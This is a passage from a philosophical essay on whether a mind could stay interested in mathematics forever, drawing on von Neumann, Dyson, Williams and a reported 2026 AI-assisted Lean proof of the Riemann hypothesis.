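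Both sides can accept that there are endlessly many theorems and that most are dull. They disagree about whether discoveries resemble independent draws from a fixed pool. If earlier discoveries led to better ones, so that each theorem's expected score were a fixed amount higher than the last, records would keep arriving at a steady rate. Faster work could have a similar effect even if the pool didn't improve. A mind that every year doubled the total number of theorems it had examined would set about 0.69 records a year forever, although it would need exponentially growing resources. Yudkowsky expects minds to keep growing in roughly this way, while Bostrom expects the best discoveries to be behind us.

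Bostrom's forecast and the premise that interest needs learnable novelty also involve different standards. The forecast concerns importance, where being second counts for little. The premise requires only something new to learn, and a chess player can enjoy a game that isn't the best she has ever played. In the record model, a mind that cares only about records finds about 7.5 interesting theorems in the first thousand and fewer than 14 more in the rest of the first billion. A mind satisfied by anything in the top 1% keeps finding about ten in every thousand.

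That steady supply is worth having only if the theorems in the top 1% keep teaching different lessons. Suppose there were only a hundred lessons, and each theorem taught one at random. A mind would have learned about 63 of them after a hundred theorems and more than 99 after five hundred, and nearly everything after that would be repetition, however deep the proofs. Porter worries that mathematics might be like this on a much larger scale, with a finite amount of "qualitative novelty." Yudkowsky replies that a mind can see some lessons only after it has learned others, so nobody can count them in advance. The measurements of Mathlib don't show which of them is right, because they cover only what people have found so far.

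Even if there is always more mathematics to learn, a mind with a fixed amount of memory can't retain all of it. With $N$ bits, it has only $2^N$ possible states, so it must eventually forget something or stop learning. To stay interested in mathematics forever without relearning what it has forgotten, a mind would need more and more memory, and material to build it from.

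## Whether mathematics can do without the physical world

Mathematics may need the physical world for ideas as well as for material to build memory from. Mathematicians who took no ideas from the world might eventually run out of good subjects. The two needs are separate, because a mind with unlimited memory could still have nothing worth studying, and one with plenty of good problems could lack the memory to work on them.

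### Von Neumann's warning

In *The Mathematician* (1947), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the best mathematical ideas come from the natural sciences. His main examples were geometry and calculus. Geometry began as an empirical science, and he thought it never quite stopped being one. Mathematicians had long doubted Euclid's fifth postulate, which concerns parallel lines, and von Neumann thought this was because it involves the whole infinite plane, which nobody can observe. Felix Klein settled the logical question with a purely mathematical model in which the postulate fails. But the final answer came from physics, when general relativity changed how people understood the geometry of space.

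Calculus grew out of practical problems too. Johannes Kepler's early work on volumes was about measuring kegs, and Isaac Newton developed calculus together with mechanics. Mathematicians had no rigorous version for 150 years after Newton, yet they made some of their most important advances in that period.

Von Neumann accepted that abstract algebra, topology and set theory had moved very far from experience. Once mathematicians have an idea, he thought, they develop it mainly for its beauty, as artists would. He warned that a field far from its empirical source may follow "the line of least resistance" and split into "a multitude of insignificant branches". Its style starts out classical and becomes baroque. The only remedy he could see was to bring in more or less directly empirical ideas again, and he expected this to remain true.

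Under his prediction, a degenerate field could still produce theorems, even faster than before, but few would be worth reading. If he was right, defenders of the outside-supply argument can concede that a mind can produce learnable novelty for itself, but argue that this novelty gets worse unless the world keeps supplying new subjects.

The warning is hard to test, however. Von Neumann named no fields that had turned baroque, writing that he could easily give examples but that they would be too technical. He also allowed that a field may stay healthy if neighbouring subjects have closer ties to experience, or if its leaders have exceptionally good taste. Someone who believes the warning can therefore explain a dull abstract field by its isolation and a lively one by its neighbours or leaders.

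### Arnold's cheap experiments

In *On teaching mathematics*, the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold (1997) went further and called mathematics "the part of physics where experiments are cheap". He thought that mid-twentieth-century attempts to separate mathematics from physics had been catastrophic. He described a French primary school pupil who, when asked what 2 + 3 was, answered "3 + 2, since addition is commutative" and didn't know the sum. Arnold wanted children to see that 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3 by counting soldiers first by ranks and then by files.

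This is evidence about teaching, though, and a subject that is a bad place for children to start can still fascinate experts. Arnold's account of research is more relevant. He thought that mathematicians, like other scientists, observe special cases, guess a pattern and then look for counterexamples. One of his examples is the number of ways to write an odd number as a sum of an odd number of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. For 3 there are two ways, 3 and 1 + 1 + 1. The counts for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so nearly everyone would expect 32 for 11, but the count is 29.

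The result is surprising, but it can be found by patient work on paper without new data, so this is internal novelty. If most of mathematics is like this, a mathematician can keep experimenting without leaving her room. Arnold's view sounds more hostile than von Neumann's to the idea that mathematics can do without the physical world, but it is less of a threat to that idea.

### Subjects that grew from within

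The English number theorist G. H. Hardy defended pure mathematics in 1940, seven years before von Neumann's essay. He held that a theorem should be both beautiful and serious. A serious theorem, for him, connects significant ideas, whether or not it has a practical use. That 8712 is four times its own reversal, 2178, is the kind of fact he considered a mere curiosity, because it leads nowhere. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is serious, and it immediately raises the new question of how many primes there are below a given number. To answer that, mathematicians needed the theory of functions, a much deeper subject.

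Hardy's standard is based on a result's connections to the rest of mathematics. Insignificant branches have few such connections, so mathematicians can use the standard to avoid them without consulting the physical world. It also agrees fairly well with Gangloff's finding that people single out theorems whose proofs draw on several subfields. But if the whole subject turned baroque, a baroque theorem with many connections would still meet the standard.

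Algebraic number theory is a good example of a field that grew mainly from problems inside mathematics. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to use larger systems of numbers to answer questions about whole numbers. *Richard Dedekind y la arquitectura del continuo aritmético* (2019), a study of Dedekind's work on arithmetic, mentions that Dirichlet used such a system to prove Fermat's last theorem for fifth powers. But in some of these systems numbers break down in more than one way. Among the numbers of the form $a+b\sqrt{-5}$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers,

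$$6 = 2\times 3 = (1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$$

and none of the four factors breaks down any further.

Ernst Kummer met the same difficulty in systems built from the solutions of $x^n=1$. In a letter of October 1845 he described "ideal" prime factors, which need not be numbers in the system. In the example above, three ideal primes $A$, $B$ and $C$ are enough. If $2=A^2$, $3=BC$, $1+\sqrt{-5}=AB$ and $1-\sqrt{-5}=AC$, both ways of writing 6 become $A^2BC$, and its factorisation is unique again. Kummer never explicitly defined an ideal factor, and recognised one only by the numbers it divided. Richard Dedekind later replaced each ideal factor with a set of ordinary members of the system, called an ideal. An ideal contains the sum and difference of any two of its members, and the product of any member with any number in the system.

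*Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers* (2011) argues that Kummer's motivation for inventing ideal numbers came from Carl Jacobi's work on certain sums in the same number systems, though he probably thought about Fermat's last theorem from time to time. People often say that he invented them to prove that theorem, which Arnold dismissed as a sporting achievement. *Fragments of a History of the Concept of Ideal* (2023) says that geometry influenced him too, through what Jean-Victor Poncelet and Michel Chasles had written about making theorems as general as possible. Kummer also compared his factors to chemical elements to illustrate how they worked, but he didn't need the result of any experiment.

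### Whether another branch can replace experience

In Kummer's case, other branches of mathematics supplied the problems and some of the ideas that von Neumann expected from experience. But experience also forces people to deal with a problem. Von Neumann pointed out that a physicist's problems usually come from outside, often as a contradiction between theory and experiment that somebody must resolve, while a mathematician who gets stuck is free to work on something else. Mathematicians could therefore have ignored the two factorisations of 6, even though these are as hard to deny as any measurement.

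Von Neumann would probably have answered that number theory had the right neighbouring subjects. His exception covers only neighbouring subjects that are closer to experience, so a field can take its ideas from another field, but some field in the chain must take them from the physical world. Geometry did, and presumably so did counting. Kummer's work therefore shows that one field can do very well on ideas from other branches, but it can't show that all of mathematics could do so at once.

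A fair test would have to fix a measure of a field's health in advance, such as how often other fields use its new results. Researchers could then check whether this measure falls as a field goes longer without a problem from outside mathematics. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because mathematicians with good taste may prefer fields where physics has just supplied new problems. *How Applied Mathematics Became Pure* (Maddy, 2008) places the rise of pure mathematics in the nineteenth century, so there are also only about two hundred years to study. Settling the matter would require cutting a community of mathematicians off from every other science for several centuries, which nobody is likely to do.

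If von Neumann was right, a mind still wouldn't need to explore all the time. He called for empirical ideas when a field shows signs of becoming baroque, and a mind with a large store of old observations could return to those for a while, though it's unclear whether they would last forever.

### Why a fixed memory must repeat itself

The need for physical resources is much easier to establish. Consider a closed mind, which receives nothing from outside, and suppose that it is deterministic, so that its present state fixes its next one. If it has $N$ bits of memory, including any notes, clocks and half-finished calculations, it has $2^N$ possible states. Write $s_0$ for its starting state and $s_t$ for its state after $t$ steps. The list

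$$s_0,\ s_1,\ s_2,\ \dots,\ s_{2^N}$$

has $2^N+1$ entries, one more than the number of possible states, so two of them must be the same. Suppose that $s_i=s_j$, with $i$ earlier than $j$. The same state always leads to the same next state, so $s_{i+1}=s_{j+1}$, $s_{i+2}=s_{j+2}$ and so on. From step $i$ onwards, the mind goes round the same loop forever.

With ten bits, a mind can store one number from 0 to 1,023, and it must repeat itself within 1,024 steps. It may do so much sooner. Suppose that at each step it squares its number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,024. Starting from 0, it goes through

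$$0,\ 1,\ 2,\ 5,\ 26,\ 677,\ 602,\ 933,\ 90,\ 933,\ 90,\ \dots$$

and alternates between 933 and 90 from then on, having used nine of its 1,024 states. Random events could break the loop but wouldn't help much. The mind would still have only 1,024 states, and whenever it came back to one, it would have no memory of having been there before.

This rules out even Bostrom's very dull superintelligence that only calculates pi. The output of a closed deterministic machine with a fixed memory must eventually repeat, but the digits of pi never settle into a repeating block. A short program for pi can run forever only if it keeps getting more memory.

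In 1998 Sandberg worked out how slowly a mind's memory could grow without forcing it to repeat itself. A mind with $N$ bits must add at least one more before it has taken $2^N$ steps, so after $t$ steps it needs roughly $\log_2 t$ bits. At a billion steps a second, a hundred bits would last about 40 trillion years. But a simple counter can also avoid repeating itself, without learning anything. A mind that keeps even a hundred bits from each theorem it learns needs a hundred million bits for a million theorems. A mind willing to forget could manage with a fixed memory by rediscovering the same things, as Peer does on his skyscraper.

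### Dyson's endless thought

More memory normally takes more matter, and using it takes energy. In *Time Without End*, Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether life in a cooling universe could think forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that creatures can take on any physical form, and that an exact copy of a creature would have the same experiences more slowly if it and its surroundings were colder. At half the temperature, the copy would think at half the speed and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

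Cooling down isn't enough, because thinking produces heat and a cold body is bad at getting rid of it. Below a certain temperature, the creature would produce heat faster than it could radiate it away. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature thinks for a while, then sleeps while its radiator gets rid of the heat. In his example, its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to $t^{-3/8}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. The total amount of thinking it does and the total energy it uses are then proportional to

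$$\int^{\infty} t^{-3/4}\,dt = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int^{\infty} t^{-9/8}\,dt < \infty$$

so it has infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live like this forever on about as much energy as the sun gives off in eight hours. The catch is the waiting. In the long run, each doubling of the total amount of thought takes sixteen times as long by the clock.

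Dyson knew that memory was a problem too. He thought it "hardly worthwhile to be immortal" if one had to erase all trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. A digital memory needs more atoms to grow, so he proposed an analog one, which stores information in a continuous quantity such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, one can measure the angle to more digits, and the number of digits grows as $\log t$. In Dyson's example thinking grows as $t^{1/4}$, so the memory also grows as the logarithm of the amount of thinking. By Sandberg's calculation, that is about the slowest growth that avoids repetition. Dyson admitted that such slow growth would severely limit how fast his creatures could acquire permanent new knowledge.

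### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Astronomers later found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes Dyson's plan much less promising. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, consider the simplest explanation, a cosmological constant, in which empty space has a fixed energy density. In that case, space contains faint radiation whose temperature never falls. A creature can't stay colder than this radiation without spending energy on refrigeration. The energy needed for each thought therefore stops falling, and a finite supply allows only finitely many thoughts.

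Exploration would fail as well. In roughly 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have stretched the light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies by a factor of more than 5,000. After a little more than two trillion years, that light will be too stretched for anyone to detect. Someone who needed new data from distant galaxies to stay interested would stop getting it long before the energy ran out.

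Krauss and Starkman argue that Dyson's plan fails even without a cosmological constant. Hibernating creatures need an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, leaving nobody awake to repair it. A computer can in principle run on almost no energy if it runs slowly enough and never erases anything. But Krauss and Starkman calculate that machines sent out to collect matter and energy could recover only a finite amount in any expanding universe. With finite material a civilisation has finite memory, so it must either erase something, which takes energy, or keep reshuffling the same data in a loop, as in the ten-bit example.

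Dyson had an answer to part of this. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts that his plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but that he later defended its central idea by replacing digital computers with analog ones. An analog mind has no fixed list of states, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it directly. It would still have to tell its states apart, and radiation at a constant temperature would probably blur them.

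The physics isn't settled. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) points out that whatever drives the acceleration may change with time, though life eventually ends in most of the models it considers. Krauss and Starkman mention that a civilisation might escape into a new universe, but they regard this as far more speculative than the rest of their argument. They also put the limits more than $10^{50}$ years away, so the limits matter only to someone who means *forever* literally.

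### The pi enthusiast's computer

The reader who called pi endlessly interesting in 2012 counted among its pleasures building supercomputers and all the sciences needed to build them. Calculating pi has changed a great deal. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) describes how, in 1853, William Shanks, a schoolmaster in a small English coal-mining town, sent a printer a book giving pi to 607 decimal places. In 2025 the technology site StorageReview calculated 314 trillion digits on one server in 110 days, using about 4,305 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirms this as a record.

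At its peak, the calculation filled about 1.6 million gigabytes of disk, or just over five bytes per digit. Yee and Kondo, in *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, report a similar ratio for their 2013 run. They checked their result in 46 hours with a formula that finds base-16 digits at a chosen position without calculating all the earlier ones. Someone could use such a formula to print pi with very little memory, but it would take far longer because they would have to start again for each new position.

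Physical failures also interrupt calculations. Hard drive errors stopped Yee and Kondo's calculation five times. According to Numberworld's *News (2025)*, the previous record run, of 300 trillion digits, lost about 50 days, mostly to problems such as power cuts and unreliable air conditioning.

StorageReview's account of a record pi calculation is nearly all about disks, cooling and processors, and hardly mentions pi itself. People who enjoy this sort of record are learning about machines, which is external novelty, so their interest is weak evidence that mathematics alone can keep a mind interested. The interest of someone trying to prove that all ten digits appear equally often in pi is much better evidence, since that person may need only paper.

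The mathematician can do "without physical exploration" only in the sense that she needs no new data to prove her theorems. Over an endless life, somebody would still have to find matter for her growing memory and energy to run it. She could leave that search to machines and take no interest in what they found. According to the outside-supply argument, she needs the physical world to give her things to think about, but in this case it would provide only the resources she needs in order to think.

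## Whether solved problems and endless inquiry stay interesting

A mind with endless mathematics to explore, and endless memory and energy, might still stop caring about mathematics. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a human being in this position eventually would, because of her character rather than a shortage of things to do.

### Williams on endless life

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her 42 years old for three hundred years. She has become bored and cold, refuses another dose, and dies. Williams suggests that by then she had been through everything that could mean anything to a woman with her character.

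His argument uses a distinction between desires. Many desires take it for granted that one will be alive. A man who expects to be alive tomorrow would rather not have toothache, but this gives him no reason to be alive tomorrow. Wanting to finish a proof is different, because it can make him want to live long enough to finish it. Williams calls a desire like this categorical. In outline, he argues:

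1. A person has reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. An endless life is worth wanting only if she remains the same person throughout, and if that life suits the aims that make her want to go on living now.
3. Her character either stays much the same or keeps changing without limit.
4. If it stays the same, her categorical desires will eventually give out, and everything after that will bore her.
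5. If it keeps changing, the later life won't suit her present aims, and may not even be hers.
6. So an endless life isn't worth wanting.

If step 4 is right, the remedy proposed in the outside-supply argument doesn't work. Elina Makropulos had three centuries to explore the world and was still bored.

Step 5 is a problem for Yudkowsky's growing minds. A woman who loves number theory today might become a mind that proves theorems she can't yet state. That mind may be fascinated, but Williams would ask why she should look forward to its pleasures. One answer is that first-year students are in a similar position, and many of them very much look forward to mathematics they don't yet understand.

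Williams anticipated the reply that an immortal should devote herself to intellectual inquiry. He argues that some people find inquiry absorbing because it suits them, and he sees no reason to think it would be as fulfilling if it were all they could ever do. And if someone loses himself in the work completely and permanently, it is less clear that *he* is the one who goes on living.

Williams also argues that the reply confuses the objects of inquiry with the satisfaction of studying them. A mathematician's pleasure in a timeless, impersonal theorem is still her own and occurs at a particular time. The idea that such pleasures are timeless, he writes, "may be a deep illusion, but it is certainly an illusion".

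This seems right, and it is a problem for the appeal to mathematics, because even a proof that interesting theorems never run out would not show that anyone stays interested in them. But Williams still needs step 4 to show that anyone must lose interest, and his main support for that step is the story of one fictional opera singer.

### Pleasures that survive repetition

John Martin Fischer, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), objects that Williams sets too high a standard. Nobody expects a life of eighty years to be absorbing at every moment, so it is odd to expect this of an endless one. Fischer also distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove to herself that she can has no reason to climb it again. But people go back to good food, sex, music and prayer, and enjoy them again if they leave enough time in between. Fischer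 thinks an endless life with a good mixture of repeatable pleasures need not be boring.

The experiments on repeated films and museum visits support him a little, since people enjoyed the repeats more than they had expected. But he addresses concerns about enjoyment better than concerns about interest.

Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa attack step 4 more directly in *Immortality without Boredom* (2009). They distinguish situational boredom, which is boredom with a particular thing, from habitual boredom, a lasting inability to take much interest in anything. Elina Makropulos suffers from habitual boredom. Repetition can easily make someone bored with a particular opera, but Bortolotti and Nagasawa argue from psychological research that it doesn't explain why some people are bored with everything. An immortal who had done everything many times therefore wouldn't have to end up like Elina.

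They conclude only that boredom isn't a necessary part of an immortal life. That leaves open how likely it is, and over an endless life even a small risk adds up. Let $p_n$ be the probability that a mathematician who is still interested loses interest for good during her $n$th century. The probability that she never does is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n)$$

If the risk of boredom is always 1% per century, this product is zero. She has about an even chance of lasting 69 centuries, but she is certain to lose interest eventually. If the risk is $1/(n+1)^2$, it falls from 25% in the first century to 11% in the second and 6% in the third, and the product is exactly one half. So the risk has to keep falling fairly fast, not just be low, for her to have a chance of staying interested forever.

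Nobody has data on whether interest in mathematics lasts beyond the first hundred years of a person's life. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre turned 100 in September 2026, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that he spoke on his birthday of "the pleasure one finds in watching mathematics move forward". Serre said he would rather describe that than the pleasure of discovery.

Discovery is the more fragile of the two pleasures. A person can prove a given theorem for the first time only once, so this pleasure is self-exhausting in Fischer's sense. Being the first person ever to prove it is even more limited, because once one person has done it, nobody else can. But proving theorems in general is repeatable as long as new ones turn up, and an old theorem may be worth going back to.

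Carl Friedrich Gauss kept returning to quadratic reciprocity after he had proved it. This law about pairs of odd primes $p$ and $q$ connects whether some square number leaves the same remainder as $p$ when divided by $q$ with the same question when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. Gauss found his first proof in 1796 and published six different proofs between 1801 and 1818, partly because he hoped to find a method that would also work for cubes and fourth powers. He had known for years that the law was true, but the chance of learning more about why kept him interested.

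### Mill's fears about music and success

John Stuart Mill worried about music much as Porter later worried about numbers. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he describes a depression that began in 1826. Music gave him no pleasure when the depression was at its worst, but it did him good once he had begun to recover. He noticed, though, that his pleasure in a tune faded with familiarity, and that only a rest or something new would restore it. He was "seriously tormented by the thought of the exhaustibility of musical combinations". He thought that because the octave has few notes, and only a small proportion of their combinations are beautiful, composers must already have found most of the good ones.

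With seven notes one can write $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, tunes ten notes long. Playing them all at five seconds each would take about 45 years. If every note can also have one of four lengths, the number of tunes goes up by a factor of about a million, and playing them all would take some 47 million years. This doesn't really answer Mill, who worried about running out of beautiful tunes. A better answer is that later composers did much of their most original work with harmony, rhythm and the sounds themselves, which his count left out. Mill compared his fear to that of the philosophers in *Gulliver's Travels* who worried that the sun would burn out, which it will, but too far in the future to have affected them.

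Mill's depression had started when he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the social reforms he hoped for came about at that very moment. He realised that he would not. He had found his happiness in working towards these reforms, and achieving them would leave him with nothing to live for.

Number theorists might have asked themselves the same question about the Riemann hypothesis, which had guided much of their subject since 1859.

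### An answer without an explanation

The hypothesis concerns how regularly the primes occur. Near a large number $t$, about one number in every $\ln t$ is prime, so the number of primes up to $x$ should be close to

$$\text{Li}(x)=\int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}$$

For the number of primes up to one million, this formula gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error never grows much faster than $\sqrt{x}$. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million is at most about 550.

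On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. Two of these programs come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

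No one had read the whole proof. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, calculates that reading the code at an ordinary speed would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days. Alpöge had also withheld a draft in ordinary language because it was unreadable. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and that the draft is about 60,000 pages. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

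So mathematicians had the answer without the explanation, and the answer alone contained remarkably little novelty. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, recalls a statement that everyone believed and nobody could prove. Someone who was already 99% sure of it gained only

$$-\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.015$$

bits from learning that it was true. Mathematicians had even worked out many of the consequences, in hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These no longer need the "if", but most of what they tell us about numbers was familiar. It was like Hume's case of being told a result without the proof.

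Some people felt a loss, which Yates compares to waking up and finding that a mountain one has always seen from the bedroom window has disappeared. But if people had cared only about whether the result was true, they would have had little reason to keep working on it after 21 November.

### Digesting the proof

In his summer 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao distinguished generating a proof from digesting it. Digestion includes explaining, refereeing and publishing the proof, as well as what he calls canonicalization, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". McBurnett, who quotes the lecture, reports that Tao considers this the most valuable part of the process. Tao expects AI to make proofs abundant, and he wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digestion.

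Mathematicians began working to understand Alpöge's proof almost at once. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a guide he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide was 164 pages long on 21 November and 265 pages the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

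On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, which McBurnett describes as roughly 58 times shorter than the original, and the compact edition has about 76,000. If the lines are similar in length, someone reading at Cutts's speed could read the readable edition in about 63 working days and the compact one in 16, though not necessarily understand them.

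*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into fourteen parts and links them to the code. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, the complex numbers at which the function equals 0. The error in estimating the number of primes up to $x$ behaves like a sum of waves, one from each zero. If a zero has real part $\beta$, its wave grows roughly like $x^{\beta}$. The Riemann hypothesis says that $\beta$ is $\tfrac12$ for every zero that matters here.

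The proof then has three steps:

1. Certain sums over primes never rise much above $\sqrt{x}$ throughout some very long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
2. A zero with $\beta>\tfrac12$ would eventually push the sums above that limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of $\tfrac12$, so none has $\beta<\tfrac12$ either.

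This already tells a reader something about why the theorem is true. But most of the difficulty is in step 1, which uses chains of about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts. These are constructions that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Rubinstein's guide stops at about the same point. By late November, people could explain fairly well how the hypothesis follows from the hard estimate, but much less well why the estimate holds.

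Others used the proof to get new results. On 29 November the company Axiom Math posted *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026). The extended hypothesis is a similar claim about the prime ideals of larger number systems, which developed out of Kummer's work. Axiom Math proved it for two large families of these systems, using three results from the literature. Much remains to be proved, since a system built from the cube root of 2, for example, belongs to neither family. The website hosting the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

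Solving a problem can produce novelty through an unexpected answer as well as a new method. In May 2026, for example, an AI system disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a week later people used ideas from the counterexample to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem.

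### Whether a proof must give understanding

Some philosophers think that what Alpöge released isn't a proof in the sense that matters. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof should be something people can share and understand. It then gives them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone else's word, since in principle they can check it themselves. By this standard, most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean code are relying on a kind of testimony. According to Cutts, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had expressed a similar view a year earlier, saying that a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis would not be a proof and that he wouldn't care that it existed.

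De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want understanding, but that seems a poor reason not to call the code a proof. The code shows that the theorem is true, which a readable argument may fail to do. McBurnett describes a rival 940-page argument, written without AI and released at around the same time. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

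The dispute over the word "proof" makes little difference to whether the problem is still interesting, because mathematicians still have to find either a proof, if De Toffoli and Duede are right, or the understanding they wanted from the proof they have.

In *Math after AI* (August 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak is fairly optimistic that people can keep up with AI. He points out that undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics with much the same brains as their cave-dwelling ancestors, because earlier generations developed the right abstractions. He expects AI to compress its findings for us in a similar way. People still might not follow every step, just as nobody checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly.

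Barak also thinks that no mathematician would stay in the profession without finding the process satisfying. For him, a large part of the satisfaction was "exploring the unknown by only using your mind". This describes the pleasure of internal novelty well, and understanding somebody else's proof provides only some of that pleasure. A reader still has to work out why each step is there, but she knows from the start that the proof works. A mathematician who mainly enjoyed not knowing might therefore find reading proofs much less satisfying than looking for them.

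### How long the interest might last

Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. An answer, then, doesn't end interest at once. But the talk took place only eleven days after the announcement, and many people may have come because an AI system had helped to solve the most famous problem in mathematics, which will stop being news. Nobody measured mathematicians' interest in the hypothesis before November, so we can't tell whether the proof made them more or less interested in the primes.

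For problems solved longer ago, we can see more of what followed, and the outcomes vary. In the Quanta discussion, the mathematician Ravi Vakil says that the best theorems leave people "waiting for the next volume", citing Fermat's last theorem. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s by establishing part of a much broader conjecture about elliptic curves. Other mathematicians extended his methods to prove the rest in 2001, and have continued to develop those methods since.

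The work that followed the proof of the four-colour theorem was less exciting. The theorem is that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Twenty years later, another team had reduced the number to 633, still far too many to check by hand. The proof had become much shorter, but it wasn't much clearer why four colours are enough. The Riemann proof is already 58 times shorter, but it could also end up not much clearer.

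A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also become so clear that nothing is left to explain. Alpöge expects this sort of improvement. In a remark McBurnett quotes, he takes real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb". If somebody finds the right definitions, students might learn the proof in a term, and experts might find it as routine as solving a quadratic equation. The Riemann hypothesis would then have supplied a lot of novelty, but not an endless amount.

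For a mind that wants to stay interested, digesting a proof has one clear advantage over discovering it. Once Alpöge had proved the hypothesis, nobody else could be the first to do so, but a step that Rubinstein has understood is still new to the next reader. This remains true if AI systems do most of the explaining. Tao thinks they explain unevenly so far, because they tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

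In *Mathematics of the Future*, which McBurnett also quotes, the mathematician Pavel Etingof and his colleague Slava Gerovitch imagine a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Gold soon becomes too common to be worth fighting over. They think theorems will similarly lose their value as a claim to fame, and understanding and judgement will matter more. They also expect AI to give people more new questions to ask. An immortal mathematician would need new questions too, since she would eventually understand any one proof as well as she ever could.

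## Machines that choose their own mathematics

Some researchers have built programs that pose new mathematical questions for themselves. Their results help test premise 2, the claim that a mind can't produce learnable novelty for itself. The programs don't have to be interested in anything for the test to work. If a program keeps finding mathematics it can learn from without new data, then a mind that enjoys learning mathematics could presumably do so too.

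The famous AI results of 2026 are no evidence that a system can find its own problems, because people had supplied the problems. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, long before Claude helped to prove it. Gangloff makes a similar point about the AI counterexample to Erdős's conjecture on unit distances and about Claude's translation of the proof of Fermat's last theorem into Lean. Both systems pursued an objective that people had fixed in advance, whereas mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and which definitions to write down.

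Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a program that discovers mathematics on its own, and the tenth is a good standard for self-supply. It applies to a program running in a closed loop, which generates theorems and concepts, adds its discoveries to what it knows and starts again. Each round should bring new discoveries, "leading to an unlimited expansion of its knowledge". By "discoveries" they mean the few results that the program selects as particularly interesting, so producing more theorems is not enough. No finite run could prove that a program meets this standard, but a run can show how long the program keeps making discoveries and what goes wrong.

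### AM and HR

Douglas Lenat built an early program of this kind, AM, in the 1970s. It started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as equality, and used about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written. Some heuristics suggested what to investigate next, and others scored the resulting concepts for usefulness and interestingness. AM arrived at the prime numbers and conjectured that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. It tested its conjectures on examples and didn't try to prove them.

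In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's eventual stall to its failure to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had uncovered. Its general rules had taken it as far as number theory, but it couldn't find rules suited to that field. Lenat next tried to have the program explore heuristics themselves, which turned out to be much harder. AM had worked by making small changes to pieces of code in the programming language LISP. Because LISP is closely related to mathematics, a small change to the code for a good concept often produced another good concept, while a similar change to a good heuristic nearly always produced a useless one. Some of AM's success therefore came from Lenat's choice of language.

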